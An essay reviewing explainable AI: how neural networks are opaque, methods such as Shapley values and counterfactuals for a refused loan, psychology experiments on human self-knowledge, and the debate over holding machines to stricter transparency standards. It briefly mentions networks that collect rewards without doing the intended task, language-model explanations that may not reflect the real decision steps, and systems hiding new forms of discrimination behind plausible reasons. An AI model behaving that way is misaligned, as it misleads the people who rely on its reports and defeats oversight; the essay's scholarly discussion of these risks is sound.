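# Can explainable AI let people understand machines as they understand other people?

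## What explainable AI offers and what it is to understand a person

Explainable AI consists of methods meant to tell people why an artificial intelligence system produced a given output, or how the system works in general. The aim goes back to the 1970s, when MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Newer systems use machine learning to learn their behaviour from examples. Because nobody writes down the steps these systems will follow, an explanation has to come from somewhere other than the program text.

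People routinely explain themselves to one another and manage with these explanations. A bank customer can ask a loan officer why he refused a loan, and the officer's colleagues can often guess his next decision. Whether explanations could give people a comparable understanding of a machine depends equally on what the explanations contain and on what understanding another person involves, which is less obvious than it seems.

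### Why a neural network is opaque

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the fixed function. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight and, given enough time, redo the arithmetic by hand.

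Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains why this is not enough. Developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the training data, but not the final values of the weights, so they may not know what any one weight contributes. The weights also interact, so another £1,000 of income might raise one applicant's score and leave another's unchanged, depending on the rest of the application. And many networks represent abstract properties that do not correspond to single weights. For example, a complete printout would have no line for steady employment, even if the network tracks it.

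Zednik borrows a definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys: a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the ones the person could cite to explain what it does. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik's example is an automated assessor of loan risk. A bank teller needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve the assessor needs to know the variables between input and output, and a regulator needs to know whether it complies with anti-discrimination law. An explanation that helps the engineer may therefore be useless to the teller.

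Complexity is also only one reason people may lack a satisfactory explanation of an algorithm's decisions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US military research agency DARPA, cites four problems listed by the computer scientist Ed Felten. A bank may keep its algorithm secret. The algorithm may be too complex for a layperson. It may use information that looks rationally justifiable and still reach unreasonable or discriminatory decisions. Or people may know how it works and want to know how that fits with the law or morality. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues expect explainable AI to help with the complexity. Secrecy is a different sort of problem, and technical methods will not settle whether a rule is just.

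### One refused loan, five kinds of explanation

Take an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, has some debts, and gets a refusal because a network's score came out too low.

The bank could offer a feature attribution, which estimates how much each fact in the application contributed to the score. One such method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation, though they hold only for applications close to this one. Another method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose the average score is 60 and this applicant's is 40. Filling in only the income lowers the score from 60 to 48, filling in only the debts lowers it to 54, and filling in both lowers it to 40. Income therefore accounts for 12 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added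 second, an average of 13. Debt accounts for 6 points if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, an average of 7. Together, the two averages make up the 20-point difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The applicant learns that income mattered nearly twice as much as debt, but not what income would have been enough.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a system to reach another decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. In general form, the system returned score p because the variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and it would have returned p′ if V had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with all else constant. Ideally the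 change is as small as possible, an idea they take from the "closest possible world" in philosophy. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. They argue that none of these purposes requires an account of the system's internal logic.

*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) contrasts counterfactuals, which show how a different outcome could come about, with LIME and Shapley values, which it classes as more descriptive. The example in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) changes two things at once, raising income from $30,000 to $35,000 and the account balance from $200 to $400. A refusal usually has several counterfactuals, and each can be true, but the one with the smallest change may not help an applicant who cannot make that change.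 Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several. They also point out that counterfactuals describe only what the system would conclude. Counterfactuals don't show how a higher income would affect the applicant's actual ability to repay.

A third option is to show the applicant similar cases, with past applicants' incomes and debts and what happened to their loans. This resembles how lawyers argue from precedent, and it suits a system that learned from such records. But the applicant still has to work out which similarity mattered in the decision.

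If the bank uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the model can also write an explanation, either as step-by-step reasoning before the decision or as a justification afterwards. Of all the forms of explanation, this looks most like what a loan officer would offer. But the network generates this text too, and even a fluent explanation may not describe the steps that led to the refusal.

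Lastly, researchers can try to map the network's internal workings, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They look for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a concept, trace how one pattern feeds into the next, and test the map by suppressing a pattern and observing the output. For the refused loan, they might find a pattern that responds to irregular income and lowers the score. An engineer or an auditor could use that finding, but the applicant would probably need someone to explain it.

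A post-hoc explanation is one that a person or program gives for an output after the fact, often using a separate, simpler model, as LIME does. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, but this has to be shown.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller (2017) complains that most work on explainable AI began with its inventors' own ideas of a good explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and draws four findings from them.

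People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. The applicant may mean "why a refusal rather than a loan?" or "why me rather than my neighbour, who earns the same?", and the answers differ. A shorter paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in noting that this makes explaining easier, because the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ, and not most of the causes. Counterfactual explanations are good at identifying such differences.

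Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes from many, their biases affect which ones they pick, and they rarely expect a complete list. They prefer causes to probabilities, so "a third of people like you default" does not satisfy them unless it comes with a reason why those people default. Explanation is also social. The explainer, usually in conversation, fits it to what the listener already seems to know. A printed list of forty attributions, however accurate, does not pick out the few causes a person would want or adapt to what that person knows.

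Miller, relying on the psychologist Bertram Malle, holds that the explanations people accept also depend on whether they take the behaviour to be intentional. People explain a stumble by its cause, but they usually explain a deliberate act by the agent's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the agent acted on. For example, the loan officer thought the applicant would default and wanted to spare the bank a loss. Sometimes people explain the reasons themselves by upbringing, mood or culture (the officer started work during a banking crisis), or they mention what made the act possible (the officer had the authority to refuse). A feature attribution has the form of a cause, but Miller, citing Malle's work with Maartje de Graaf, argues that people will expect reasons from machines too, because they ascribe human-like traits to them.

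### How people understand one another

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Its value does not depend on whether it describes the brain accurately; as Miller puts it, "it describes how we think we think". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the local shop. Someone who knows this can explain why Steve has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there.

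Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people manage this. According to the theory-theory, people apply tacit generalisations, such as that someone who wants something and believes an action will get it will tend to take that action. According to the simulation theory, they need no such rules. They imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, use their own decision-making to work out what they would do, and attribute the result to the other person. Similarly, an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather by calculating from aerodynamics or by testing a model. In the simulation theory, one's own mind is the model. This theory explains well why people often wrongly assume that others know what they themselves know. Most researchers now think that people use both methods, but the evidence does not show how much they rely on each.

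This dispute matters for machines because of an objection to simulation by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He remarked that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind can only draw on what they know of physics, which means they are using a theory. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, two defenders of simulation, agreed that simulating something radically unlike oneself takes a theory, but argued that people are enough alike to simulate one another without one. A network that scores loans seems to be too unlike people for this, as the bridge is. A clerk who imagines being in its place will learn only what a clerk would do. Language models are harder to place because they are trained on human writing.

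People understand one another through more than beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a pluralist school which holds that people also use character traits, social norms and stereotypes. A colleague who knows that the loan officer is cautious, and that the branch discourages lending to the self-employed, may not need to consider what the officer was thinking. Other critics point out that people often learn someone's reasons because the person tells them. They can then decide whether to trust the answer, and ask again. These ways of understanding depend on a character that stays the same from one case to the next and on answers that bear some relation to what produced the act, which a machine may or may not provide.

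### Understanding as a set of abilities

These accounts describe how people come to understand one another. Comparing that with how people understand machines requires a way to tell whether someone understands. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose judging this by what a person can do. They observe that philosophers, psychologists, educational researchers and engineers already measure understanding by abilities, and they sort the relevant abilities into six groups, using a system that ranks job applicants as their example.

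Recognizing is the least demanding ability, as when a manager sees that the output "10" means tenth place. Assessing means judging when an output is inadequate or carries too great a risk of being so. Predicting means estimating what the system will do with a given input, which people can sometimes learn from experience alone, as a recruitment consultant might. Intervening means working out which changes, to one's application or to the system itself, would bring about a desired result. Explaining means stating the causes of an output, or the parts of the system and how they interact. Designing is the most demanding ability and requires specifying the whole system and how its parts function, so training a black box does not count. The closest thing to a test of this ability that Speith and colleagues mention is a 2020 project that tried to reverse-engineer a network so thoroughly that people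 could set its connections by hand.

The order is only a tendency. A person may notice that outputs are bad without being able to predict them, and someone who can explain how a score arose may not know enough about lending to judge whether it was sensible.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan has objected, about the related notion of interpretability, that such abilities seem to be a consequence of interpretability rather than interpretability itself. A person who cannot speak may understand a system but be unable to explain it. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but they want a notion that is useful for research, not a metaphysical definition. The opposite worry is that people who parrot an explanation or guess luckily may seem to have an ability without understanding anything. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting is not really explaining, which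 sounds like a matter of words. Their practical advice is stronger. They suggest asking people to put the explanation differently and testing their predictions on a range of altered cases. Krishnan would also rather drop the notion of understanding and aim directly at fairness or safety. But a regulator who wants a fair system still has to be able to find out whether it is fair, which is an ability of this kind.

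The scheme was made for machines, but it carries over to people without much strain, since the loan officer's colleagues have abilities of just this sort. The two extremes drop out. Recognizing what someone said is too little to count as understanding them, and nobody could specify a friend from parts. The middle of the range yields four questions, which apply to a colleague and to a machine alike:

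- Can a person predict what it will do in a new case?
- Can the person tell when it will be wrong?
- Can the person judge its reasons, both whether they are the real ones and whether they are good?
- Can the person correct it, or coordinate with it on a shared task?

The idea of coordination comes from the study of human teams. Mueller and colleagues report that these teams depend on common ground, the knowledge that members share and maintain. A person's understanding of a machine is comparable to their understanding of another person if it is comparable on these four counts. It need not be perfect, since people misjudge each other too. A person can also have some of the four without the others. The applicant who learns of the £45,000 threshold knows one way to change the outcome and can predict one more decision, but does not know how the network would treat somebody with heavier debts.

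Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports as a measure of understanding because they cannot distinguish a sense of understanding from the abilities that should accompany it. An applicant may be satisfied with a bank's explanation and still be no better at predicting its next decision. Where the bank's interests conflict with the applicant's, it may even have a motive to give explanations that only satisfy.

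## Experiments on how well people understand one another and themselves

To judge whether people can understand machines as they understand each other, we need to know how well they can answer the same four questions about each other. Psychologists have studied parts of this closely, testing whether the reasons people give for their choices are the real ones, how accurately people infer what is on someone else's mind, and how well people still think they understand something after being asked to explain it. People do worse than most would expect, though the experimenters often chose situations in which mistakes were likely.

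### Reasons people give for their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues from several experiments that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

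In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The pair "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

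People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the impact.

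Nisbett and Wilson think that people who give a reason for their behaviour are usually applying a general theory about what causes that sort of behaviour, not consulting a memory of how they decided. If so, an outsider with the same theories should explain the behaviour just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then estimated how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who had never seen the application guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements.

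For intelligence, the participants' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' estimates had a correlation of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For the other three judgements, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. People apparently knew what had shaped their view of her intelligence because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows only the general facts of the situation.

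They acknowledge several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice because they didn't want to look silly. If a cue raises the share of people giving an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of those who gave it would have done so without the cue, so "my mother uses Tide" may often have been the real reason.

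Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and objected to the statistical tests in the job-application experiment. When they reanalysed its data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning. They thought it more productive to ask when people have such access than whether they have it. Nisbett and Wilson had also allowed that people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision or coached them in introspection. Their general claim therefore remains in dispute, but it is harder to dispute that people can be confidently wrong about a particular influence on them, even seconds later.

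### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment could reveal an error in the group as a whole, but not which shoppers the position had swayed. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect errors in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

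Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include everyone who said in a later interview that they had noticed. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose than when they had two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

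Most participants then gave reasons. Some mentioned features that only the wrong photograph had, which cannot have been why they made their choice. One man, for example, had picked a blonde woman but said he liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile that the woman in the wrong photograph did not have. Three raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real and swapped choices.

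Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, in which people normally make up their reasons and truthful reports need proof. The experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody checked the explanations of the real choices, and a true explanation can sound the same as a false one. That similarity also means that listeners can't judge whether someone's reasons are the real ones by how sincere or detailed they sound.

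Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to say so. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, later experiments took account of attention, engagement and social effects, and many participants still noticed nothing. The effect also appeared when researchers let people taste jam and smell tea and then switched the samples. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the two flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

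Still, a choice between two strangers' faces has no consequences, and people's choices are seldom swapped outside the laboratory, so they have little reason to watch for a swap. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's line of research. According to the paper, nobody was continuing that research, even though the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies.

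### Guessing what someone else is thinking

People may judge each other even less reliably than they judge themselves, but this turned out to be hard to measure. In a 1949 test, two people rated themselves and each other on traits such as self-confidence, and each predicted the other's ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* explains how someone could do well on such a test without understanding the other person. A participant who assumed that Harvard graduates are self-confident would score well with a self-confident Harvard graduate, and two people who always ticked the middle of the scale would also score well.

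The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a better method around 1990. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025) describes its current forms. Two people talk while a camera records them. One of them then watches the recording and writes down, at each pause, what they had been thinking or feeling. The other watches the same recording and guesses what the first person was thinking or feeling at each pause. Raters who took no part in the conversation judge how closely the guesses match what the first person wrote. Ickes called this match empathic accuracy. Some researchers now prefer "inferential accuracy" because people can also use the ability against others, for example to win money at poker.

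A common scoring rule gives a guess no points for different content, one for similar content and two for essentially the same content. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. For ten guesses the maximum is 20 points, so a score of 20% means four points, which could come from two guesses with essentially the same content or four with similar content.

Strangers average about 20% accuracy when inferring each other's thoughts and feelings, and close friends and married couples reach up to 35%, according to figures from Ickes quoted in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want* (Epley, 2014). In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, including Ickes, 2016), partners in 155 couples who had been together for 12 years on average scored about 20% for each other's thoughts and 21% for feelings, no better than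 Ickes's strangers. But they were discussing a conflict in their relationship, and people sometimes have a motive not to see what their partner is thinking. Earlier experiments had found that partners became less accurate when an accurate guess would have threatened the relationship.

People generally read each other's thoughts more accurately when they know each other well. Thomas and Fletcher (2003), in *Mind-reading accuracy in intimate relationships*, compared dating partners, friends of the couple and strangers, and found that accuracy rose with closeness. In a 1992 experiment, male friends read each other better than male strangers did. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* attributes this to the friends' knowledge of each other's lives, which let them follow thoughts about events outside the room, rather than to more similar personalities or more involved conversations.

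People also depend heavily on what someone says to work out what that person is thinking. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who only heard a recording did about as well as people who heard and saw it. People who saw the picture but could not make out the words did worse. Hodges and Kezer then had 326 White American students guess the thoughts of Middle Eastern men in filmed interviews. Students were more accurate when their guesses stayed close to what the men were saying. They were also more accurate when they relied more on stereotypes, contrary to Hodges and Kezer's prediction. Much of this accuracy, then, comes from listening and from general knowledge about groups rather than from special insight into the individual.

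There is some doubt about what these scores measure. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, mention a study that found no correlation between scores from Ickes's method and scores from another, in which people continuously rate how positive or negative someone feels. Hodges and colleagues also find little evidence that some people are better mind readers in general. Another worry is that Ickes's method treats a person's own report as the right answer. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a weaker objection here than they may seem, because they mostly concern what caused a judgement, whereas Ickes asks only what the thought was.

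People also overestimate how well they understand one another. Epley and his colleagues asked members of couples to predict their partner's answers to 20 questions, each on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On average, random guessing would get 2.85 exactly right. The participants got 4.9 right but believed they had got 12.6. They did better than the exact matches suggest, since predictions and answers correlated at 0.5. In another experiment, volunteers watched people lie or tell the truth about whether they were HIV positive. The volunteers expected to judge correctly 70% of the time but did so 52% of the time. Learning more about the speaker made them more confident but no more accurate.

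Epley thinks people generally do far better than chance at this and are mainly too sure of themselves. Guessing someone's unspoken thought at a given second is also unusually hard. In daily life, people more often need to predict what someone will do, and they can use the person's habits, role, promises and character to do so. *A longitudinal study of the development of emotional deception detection* cites research in which friends judged each other's personality traits more accurately than strangers did. The loan officer's colleagues may have no idea what he is thinking at eleven o'clock and still know that he will turn down an application without payslips. None of these experiments measured that kind of prediction, so they can't show that people are bad at it.

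### Understanding a judge and understanding an algorithm

People also overestimate how well they understand objects. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Researchers have found the illusion with mechanical devices, natural phenomena and public policies. One suggested cause is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it.

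Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked whether people have the same illusion about decision-makers, and whether it is stronger about humans than about algorithms. They ran three experiments, each with about 400 online participants and a different task. The tasks were judging whether a prisoner would reoffend if released on parole, assessing job applicants from video interviews, and diagnosing osteoarthritis from MRI scans. Each participant read that either a human or an algorithm did the task. Half of them rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The other half had to explain the process in detail before rating it, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

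| Decision-maker | Mean rating without explaining first | Mean rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Explaining lowered the ratings for both humans and algorithms, but more for the humans. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, and the radiologist's from 1.52 to 0.33. The recruiter kept a lead of 0.80. So if researchers ask people whether they understand humans better than machines without first having them explain, the answers will exaggerate the difference, because people overestimate their understanding of humans more.

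Bonezzi and colleagues attribute much of this to projection. People ask themselves how they would make the decision and assume that another person would make it in much the same way. They do this less with an algorithm because it seems less like them. The simulation theory of folk psychology describes a similar process. Its defenders say the process works because people are alike, but a layperson and a radiologist are not much alike in how they read an MRI scan.

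Two further experiments, with 400 participants each, tested this by manipulating projection. The same people rated their understanding before and after explaining, so the drop between the two ratings measures the illusion. The first experiment returned to parole decisions. Some participants read that ordinary people find it rather easy to judge the risk of reoffending and are pretty good at it, and others that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are very bad at it. Those who read that it was easy thought they understood their own way of judging the risk better (4.53 against 3.98). They also showed a larger illusion about the judge, with ratings dropping by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 among those who read that it was difficult. The manipulation had no statistically significant effect on the illusion about the algorithm, where ratings dropped by 0.72 and 0.91 points respectively.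 Participants' ratings of their own understanding also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than for the algorithm (0.48).

The other experiment used the radiologist again. Some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. Without this exercise, people's ratings of their understanding dropped by 1.06 points for the radiologist and 0.51 for the algorithm. With it, the drop for the radiologist was only 0.36, mainly because people claimed less understanding to begin with. The drop for the algorithm barely changed, at 0.65. Because some illusion about the radiologist remained, Bonezzi and colleagues assume that projection is not its only cause.

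They also report an experiment on recruiting in which illusory understanding led people to trust human decisions more than an algorithm's. Projection could also have the opposite effect. Someone who would be tempted to favour applicants of their own gender may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer the algorithm. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts*, gives judges' long training and tough competition as another reason to trust them. That would justify some trust even from people who have no idea how judges decide.

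The participants knew nothing about the particular judge or algorithm, and Bonezzi and colleagues say that real information about how either works might shrink the illusion or make it worse. The experiments also had no independent measure of understanding. A lower rating after a failed explanation suggests that the first rating was too high, but writing about a difficult subject could also make people too modest. The ratings cannot establish that the judge and the algorithm are equally opaque, although Bonezzi and colleagues call both black boxes. Participants never had to predict a parole decision, and someone who cannot describe how a judge weighs a case may still guess correctly that a prisoner with three recent assaults will stay in prison.

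## The argument that people are as opaque as machines

Some philosophers conclude from the research on self-knowledge that critics of opaque AI ask too much. If a loan officer can't say how he really reached a decision, and the bank lets him go on deciding, it seems unfair to demand a complete account from a neural network. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, gave this argument its best-known form. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs it in three steps:

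1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than people who make decisions.
2. If opaque AI systems are no less transparent than these people, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them.
3. So it is a mistake to demand more transparency from opaque AI systems.

Zerilli and colleagues want people to have a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to the demand that explanations reach into the "innards" of a system. They criticize a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which held that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should go into use unless it can fully explain its decisions, even if this delays the use of deep neural networks. They reply that the committee wants something from machines that human decision-makers have never supplied.

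Supporters of this argument use examples from banks and courts as well as psychology. A human credit checker may decide largely on how much he likes an applicant in the first few seconds. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to support it. Another judge may state how much weight each factor had in a sentencing decision, but not how those weights came to mind.

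People explain their actions in a few sentences about beliefs and desires. Mary, for example, might say she stayed in on Saturday because she had spent too much the week before and was saving for a home. Dennett calls this way of explaining and predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the design stance, which explains behaviour by how a thing's parts work together. Nobody asks Mary for a design explanation, and Zerilli and colleagues think machines can already offer something comparable to her answer. A car insurer's model could show that a driver's age greatly lowered the predicted risk of an accident, that night trips raised it, and that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night.

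Buckner's version of the argument concerns science more than regulation. Buckner (2021) uses "anthropofabulation" for a bias in which researchers judge other minds against a flattering picture of the human one. For example, some researchers compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas. In debates about AI, the flattering picture is that people can look inward and see what caused their decisions. Buckner challenges this picture with evidence from choice blindness and from patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. If an experimenter shows only the right hemisphere an instruction to get up and walk, the patient walks. Asked why, he may answer, using the left hemisphere, that he wanted a Coke from the kitchen.

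Buckner also describes a program that explained a network's moves in the video game Frogger with sentences learned from human players. People preferred these sentences to more accurate accounts of what had caused the moves. Buckner concludes that any fundamental problem with interpreting networks also applies to human minds, but allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard a decision must meet should depend on its stakes, not on whether a person or a machine makes it, so parole decisions call for strict checks and web-page rankings for light ones. They reject two reasons for holding machines to a stricter standard. The first is that an algorithm can affect millions of people, but so can a supreme court, they reply. The second is that machines cannot fear dismissal or prison. They argue that people need such threats only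 because their motives can lead them astray, whereas nobody can tempt a machine to behave badly. That last claim seems too hasty. Buckner discusses networks that learn from rewards and find ways to collect them without doing the intended task, which is much like responding to a bad incentive.

### Whether the hidden processes are equally safe

Hill grants that people and machines may be equally transparent but denies that this settles anything. The processes that people cannot see in themselves are much the same from person to person and change slowly, and people know from long experience roughly what they lead to. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if a bat is swung at his eyes, without knowing how his brain makes him do it. AI systems learn from very different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. The same amount of transparency might therefore be enough for a person but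 too little for a machine.

Hill gives two examples of what could go wrong. The first comes from Nick Bostrom and others, who fear that an AI system might carry out its instructions in some strange way that destroys humanity, such as turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would choose that, however poorly he understood his own mind. The second is discrimination. Human racism follows patterns that people have learned to look for, but an opaque system could develop new forms of racism and new ways to hide them. In both cases, the danger would be harder to notice if the system could produce plausible reasons afterwards.

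Zerilli and colleagues could answer that this is their own principle. Hill does not object to machines as such, and would be equally wary of a new kind of human who changed as fast and cared as little about other people. So Hill also wants one standard for everyone, based on risk. But this only rebuts the charge of unfairness. If hidden machine processes are riskier than human ones, the same standard requires more transparency from machines, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

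A better reply is that regulators can check whether a process is safe without seeing how it works. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues recommend periodic monitoring, including independent reviews. This would probably catch a bank's system that refused too many women in ordinary cases. It would be less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test, which is the kind Hill worries about. Hill's argument depends on how common such behaviour is, which remains an empirical question.

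### When the design matters

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard. One of their two arguments starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability system, which pushed the nose down. Someone taking the intentional stance would explain this by saying that the system believed the aircraft was climbing and decided to correct it. That explanation doesn't help engineers prevent another crash. They need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

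Human behavior sometimes needs a design explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, a doctor explains the shouting by the disorder, not by a desire to insult people. But engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design, according to Günther and Kasirzadeh, while nobody can do the same with a brain. People are also more responsible for what they design than for how other people's brains work. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default, although the drawbacks may sometimes be too great.

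Zerilli and colleagues have a partial answer, since they accept that an explanation can suit one audience and fail another. An accident investigator and a refused applicant want different things. The crash is also an awkward example for a debate about opaque networks, because engineers had written the rules of the stability system and investigators could find the flaw by studying the design. The case is better evidence for using readable designs than for what anyone could learn by inspecting an unreadable one.

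Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument does concern opaque networks. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures, using 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, that represent the colours of pixels. One intermediate quantity, x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, largely determines its answer. Nobody can translate that quantity into a belief, such as that dogs have four legs. Changing pixel x₂ to blue might make the network find a dog in one picture but make no difference in another. Dennett allows talk of a system's beliefs only where it helps to predict what the system will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore argue that his intentional stance does not apply to this network, which they call a proper black box. An explainer could offer an approximation in ordinary words, but nobody could check whether it matched what the network computed.

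They infer that people must rely on design explanations for such systems. This inference is weaker than the rest of the argument, because the formula is already a design explanation and tells a human reader almost nothing. The example also suits images better than loans. An applicant can understand an explanation in terms of income and debt even if the network combines them in ways that nobody can put into words. That explanation may be inaccurate, but Zerilli and colleagues would say the same of the loan officer's.

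### Courts, committees and colleagues

A loan officer also works among people who can check his reasoning. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) summarises the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's objection that the equal-opacity argument compares machines with isolated individuals. Judicial norms and other social checks govern human decisions and may make up for the limits of individual minds. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of solicitors. Clients often follow legal advice without hearing everything behind it, but the solicitor must meet professional standards and be ready to explain and justify the advice if asked.

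Zerilli and colleagues anticipated this objection and think people overrate such checks. Litigants often need permission to appeal, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges as well as juries. Groups make their members give reasons, but not necessarily good ones. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", though this gave no reason for going first. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that a photocopier queue is not a public committee, but point out that a lone person is less transparent than a group for the same reason that a lone machine is.

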